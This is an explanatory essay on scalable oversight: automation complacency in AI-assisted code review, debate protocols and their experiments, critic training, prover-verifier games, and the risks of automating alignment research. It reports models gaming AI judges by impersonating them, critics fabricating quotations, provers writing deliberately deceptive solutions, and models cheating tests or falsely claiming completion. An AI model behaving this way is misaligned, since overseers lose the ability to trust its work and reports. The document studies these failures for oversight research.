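In an essay on AI-generated work in organisations, Fahn and Li write that people check less carefully once they believe a system has already checked the work, because careful reading seems less worthwhile. They refer to evidence on algorithm-assisted evaluation but don't name any studies.

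*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those given an AI review mostly looked at the places it flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The experiment used an older model, and a better one would flag more of the serious problems, but developers who looked only at the flagged places would still miss whatever the model left out.

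A survey respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that human reviewers would assume the code had no problems beyond those the bot mentioned. Trębacz has already seen people at OpenAI rely on the AI reviewer's approval, though the company also reports that fewer merged changes later need a bug fix.

The effect on combined accuracy can be large. Suppose a person working alone catches 60 per cent of serious bugs and an AI reviewer catches 50 per cent. If the person still caught 60 per cent of the bugs that the AI missed, together they would catch 80 per cent. If the person caught only 20 per cent of those, the total would be 50 + 0.2 × 50, or 60 per cent, no better than the person alone.

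A better AI reviewer reduces this problem on average. One that catches 72 per cent of bugs does better than the person in the example, even if nobody else looks at the code. But suppose it catches only 10 per cent of the bugs that can only be found with knowledge of the company's business. Together, the AI reviewer and a less attentive person would catch 28 per cent of those bugs, compared with 60 per cent before the company bought the AI reviewer. The average can therefore improve while more of these company-specific bugs are missed.

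Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs in their test. People had caught half of the bugs, and the agent found 64.2 per cent of the half they missed. If the agent had done as well on those as on the whole set, the total would have been 86 per cent, so people and AI seem to share some blind spots too. The calculation assumes that people would have read the code just as carefully with the agent's comments in front of them, which the experiment with 29 developers gives a reason to doubt.

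Human scrutiny doesn't always fall when firms adopt AI tools. In Chen and Stratton's data, human reviews became longer after firms adopted coding agents, and most of those firms had also bought AI review tools. In popular open-source projects, however, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

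*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45 per cent of the pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68 per cent of those with comments only from people. Maintainers may leave AI reviewers to handle the changes that don't interest them, so the lower merge rate doesn't show that the AI reviews were worse.

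A team can check how carefully its members still read code by planting a few known bugs in changes that the AI reviewer has passed, then removing the bugs before release. It can also hide the AI's comments until a person has finished reading, which keeps the person's search independent but doesn't save them any time.

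## What if people cannot judge the output at all?

Planted bugs can test a reviewer because whoever planted them knows where they are. For some work, nobody knows where the errors are. Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page argument that its successor will be safe to release, and even the best researchers can't tell whether such an argument is sound. They can't prepare an answer key, label examples for training a verifier, or measure how many errors a reviewer misses. If they reward the arguments that convince them, the system learns to write convincing arguments, whether or not the successor is safe.

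Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. Many of these methods replace a question people can't answer with smaller ones they can.

### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

Computer scientists have studied a mathematical version of this problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover without having to trust it.

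Suppose a colour-blind checker holds two balls that look the same to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two colours can always tell. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess. If she repeats the test 20 times, the chance of guessing right every time is less than one in a million. The checker can therefore become convinced that the balls differ in colour, even though she can't see the difference.

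Interactive proofs can also establish claims that have no known short certificate. A prover with unlimited computing power could convince the clerk in the exam example that no clash-free timetable exists. But the claim has to be an exact mathematical statement, which rules out claims like "this system is safe".

### One round of debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the opponent can win by finding it and pointing it out.

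*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation takes about a million steps, each of which combines two bits (zeros or ones) into a new one. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts her answer or names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits, and then three more bits for the step's two inputs and its result. Bob wins if the result doesn't follow from the inputs.

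If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. He can't win if every step is right. The judge can therefore decide whether the answer to a million-step calculation is correct by reading 23 bits.

In theory, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a step.

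Real debaters have limited power, and in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out how a dishonest one could exploit this. Alice, the dishonest debater, can give an argument so long and tangled that her opponent, Bob, knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. If he picks one of a thousand steps at random, the judge will probably see a sound step and side with Alice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that avoid this problem for some kinds of claim. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which, because closely examining one of the 66 at random gives him about a one in four chance of exposing her. After ten random picks, the chance that he has missed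 every false one is about 5 per cent.

If Alice says that only 50 studies support the assumption, one mistake could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules, Alice therefore loses if Bob shows that her claim is too sensitive to small errors.

Alice can defend each study by breaking it into smaller claims, which are debated under the same rules. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are almost a million claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each level, he exposes a lie in one debate out of 64, and 190 debates give him a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do substantially better if the debaters treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

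The restriction on sensitive claims rules out many arguments. A proof with 50 necessary steps fails if any one of them is wrong, so Alice would have to find an argument with more redundancy. This is possible when many studies bear on a question, but harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

### Debates with people and AI models as judges

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so those experiments partly tested who could find the best quotation. Later experiments didn't hide any text from the judge.

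*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison experiment, a single copy argued for one of the statements. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

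| Judge | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but 58 per cent is close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The group with one adviser finished nine points lower but had started ten points higher, so the two groups are hard to compare. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In discussions among similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, which suggests that wrong answers can be more persuasive.

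Whether a critic helps an AI judge seems to depend on how much better the critic is at checking than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

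In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less once they had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Rounds of argument after the first critique did not measurably help any pair. This explanation of the two failures is tentative because there were only five pairs, but a developer could test it in advance by measuring how well the critic and the judge each classify solutions already known to be right or wrong.

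### Training with a critic

These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. When debate is used in training, the debaters can also learn which arguments persuade the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

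In one round of training, the model plays Alice and writes a solution, then plays Bob and writes a critique of up to 150 words. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Alice and Bob learn from these rewards, while the judge stays the same.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy didn't collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the answer key.

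The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the collapse is valuable because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The critic also caused problems. Without a word limit, it soon won nearly every debate by writing at great length, which persuaded the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors. A rebuttal from Alice offset much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, but a strict word limit can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

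*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI judges of school mathematics were also easy to exploit in training. The answers they wrongly accepted were ordinary incorrect solutions, so a developer can't rely on odd phrases to detect the problem.

### Answers written to be checked

A developer can also train the generator to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. Their verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. One round of the game works as follows:

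1. The verifier learns from solutions with known answers to give correct ones a higher score than wrong ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a high reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

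OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution reached 36 by claiming 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, the solution made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75. Its arithmetic was right, so a reader who checked only the multiplications would accept it.

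The game is designed to produce two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those written to deceive it. Trained models can only approximate both. In Kirchner and colleagues' tests, larger verifiers were harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable.

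The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. After the prover had trained only for correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging its original ones. After the game, the helpful solutions were about as easy to judge as the original ones, but the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did from training for correctness alone, reaching about 60 per cent on these problems instead of about 80. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

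In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the tax by splitting the work between two models. They trained a solver only for accuracy, and a translator then rewrote each solution in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and 56.9 per cent were still right after translation. A single prover trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3 per cent. The models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

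Both versions of the game need an answer key to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They could still help with work that has no answer key if the trained model keeps writing checkable solutions there, but neither experiment tested this.

### Should AI do the research on its own safety?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a leading plan for AI far beyond human ability is to let AI agents do more and more of this research. Each generation of agents would help show that the next one is safe. People would then have to judge research they might not have been able to do themselves.

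Leike argues that evaluating research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. If so, a few people could supervise a large amount of AI research. In the January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", while listing earlier models that cheated on tests or lied.

Some alignment work fits this plan. In an experiment by Anthropic, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Their methods raised safety scores more than experienced researchers' ideas did, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The improvement also held in a separate test with longer conversations. The agents could make progress because they had a score to improve, but a high score is evidence of safety only if the tests measure the right thing.

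In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can check some results by experiment, such as whether a training method makes a model lie less often on a given test, and others with formal methods, such as a theorem about debate. Neither kind of check is available for conceptual research, such as an argument that a test for lying will still work on a system clever enough to recognise the test.

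Bowkis and colleagues think safety decisions depend heavily on this last kind of work. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because people's judgement is systematically wrong, as when nineteenth-century physicists believed light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

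Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but a false belief that an AI system is safe may come to light only after the system has done serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify". A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly argued that people can measure progress in AI capabilities by, for example, revenue and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement and may not allow a second try.

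Evidence can also mislead even when each study is sound. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. They run ten tests that a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten tests rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, in which case every system passes. Then the chance of scheming falls only to about 9 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods can't deal with such shared uncertainty because they assume that the judge can easily combine the answers to smaller questions.

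### Persuasive wrong work

One objection to Leike's plan, made by a commenter on his post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, is that selecting research for its appeal to reviewers also selects for errors that reviewers miss. The commenter concluded that evaluation is then no easier than generation. As with resampling, if sound proposals are rare, most accepted ones can be flawed even when reviewers seldom make mistakes. Training the agents on accepted proposals would then make their flawed proposals more convincing.

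Another commenter replied that it is unclear how serious this problem is for alignment research, because persuasive but flawed proposals might not survive close reading by the best researchers. Defenders of the plan also point out that reviewers can use AI to look for flaws. Delegation then requires only that people using AI can evaluate research better than they can produce it. They would still review the most important results, so they could notice recurring errors and correct for them.

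This reply works well for flaws that someone can demonstrate, such as an experiment that fails when another team repeats it. It is weaker for judging whether the evidence is sufficient, where the AI reviewer and the AI researcher may make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that human feedback in training removes only the errors people notice. They expect some of the remaining errors to look unlike human mistakes, which would make them harder to spot.

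Models already present failures as successes. Bowkis and colleagues report that when a programming task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 per cent of the time. People can detect these failures because they know the tasks are impossible, but nobody knows in advance whether an open research question has an answer.

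Carlsmith also discusses a critic who thinks that training for long-term human approval would produce good work in most fields but not in alignment, because developers can't penalise the failure that matters most, an AI takeover. After one, they can no longer train the system. Carlsmith grants that current methods may prove inadequate for sophisticated intellectual work in general, but is unsure whether the critic thinks this includes research on AI capabilities. If it does, the systems would also take longer to become dangerous.

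Even the parts of research that seem easy to check may involve this kind of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give writing the code for an experiment as an example of a task with clear criteria. The criteria are clear for a competition problem with a complete test suite, but a researcher's description of an experiment rarely covers unusual data, numerical errors or everything else that could distort the result. Someone has to decide whether the code does what the experiment was meant to do, and no automatic test can settle that unless people have already written down the purpose in full.

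Suppose a team asks an agent to find training methods that raise a score, and the agent's scoring code contains a mistake that favours one method. All the software tests may pass, because they check only that the program runs and the data reach the right place. The team then adopts a poor method and may drop a better one. Repeating the process may not reveal the mistake, because researchers are more likely to investigate a disappointing result than one they hoped for. Bowkis and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that tasks with apparently clear criteria contain many judgement calls about details. Defenders of delegation reply that most of these calls don't matter much, but somebody still has to find the important ones.

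### How to make the work easier to check

Researchers can make more of this work checkable by asking for predictions. An agent that claims to understand why models deceive users should be able to predict how a new model will behave in tests that nobody has run yet. People can then compare the predictions with the results, even if they can't follow the theory. The tests are more useful when rival theories disagree about the result, since a prediction that every theory makes is weak evidence for any one of them. But a theory that predicts the results of harmless tests may still fail in a situation where the model could gain real power.

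Replication can expose coding mistakes and lucky results. A second team should write its own code from the description of the experiment, preferably with a different model to reduce shared mistakes. But if both teams use the same flawed test for deception, they may get the same wrong result.

Smaller claims also help. "This training method halved the rate of lying on these three tests" is much easier to check than "this method makes models honest". A long safety argument could list such claims separately and mark the essential ones, so that people know which to check most carefully. If part of the argument is mathematical, an agent can supply a formal proof, and people then need to check only the statement and its assumptions.

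Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing a large body of research so that people can read it. One agent would replace it with a few new studies that capture its findings, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The better the predictions, the less the new studies have left out. But if the original research was wrong, studies that capture its findings accurately will be wrong too.

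They also propose testing oversight methods on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Non-experts could use debate to judge work in a field where experts can check their verdicts, or AI agents could continue research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ended. Another team could hide errors in papers and count how many the reviewers find. These tests would show how often a method fails on work that experts can still judge. Applying the same failure rate to work that no expert can judge requires assuming that the errors there are no harder to find.
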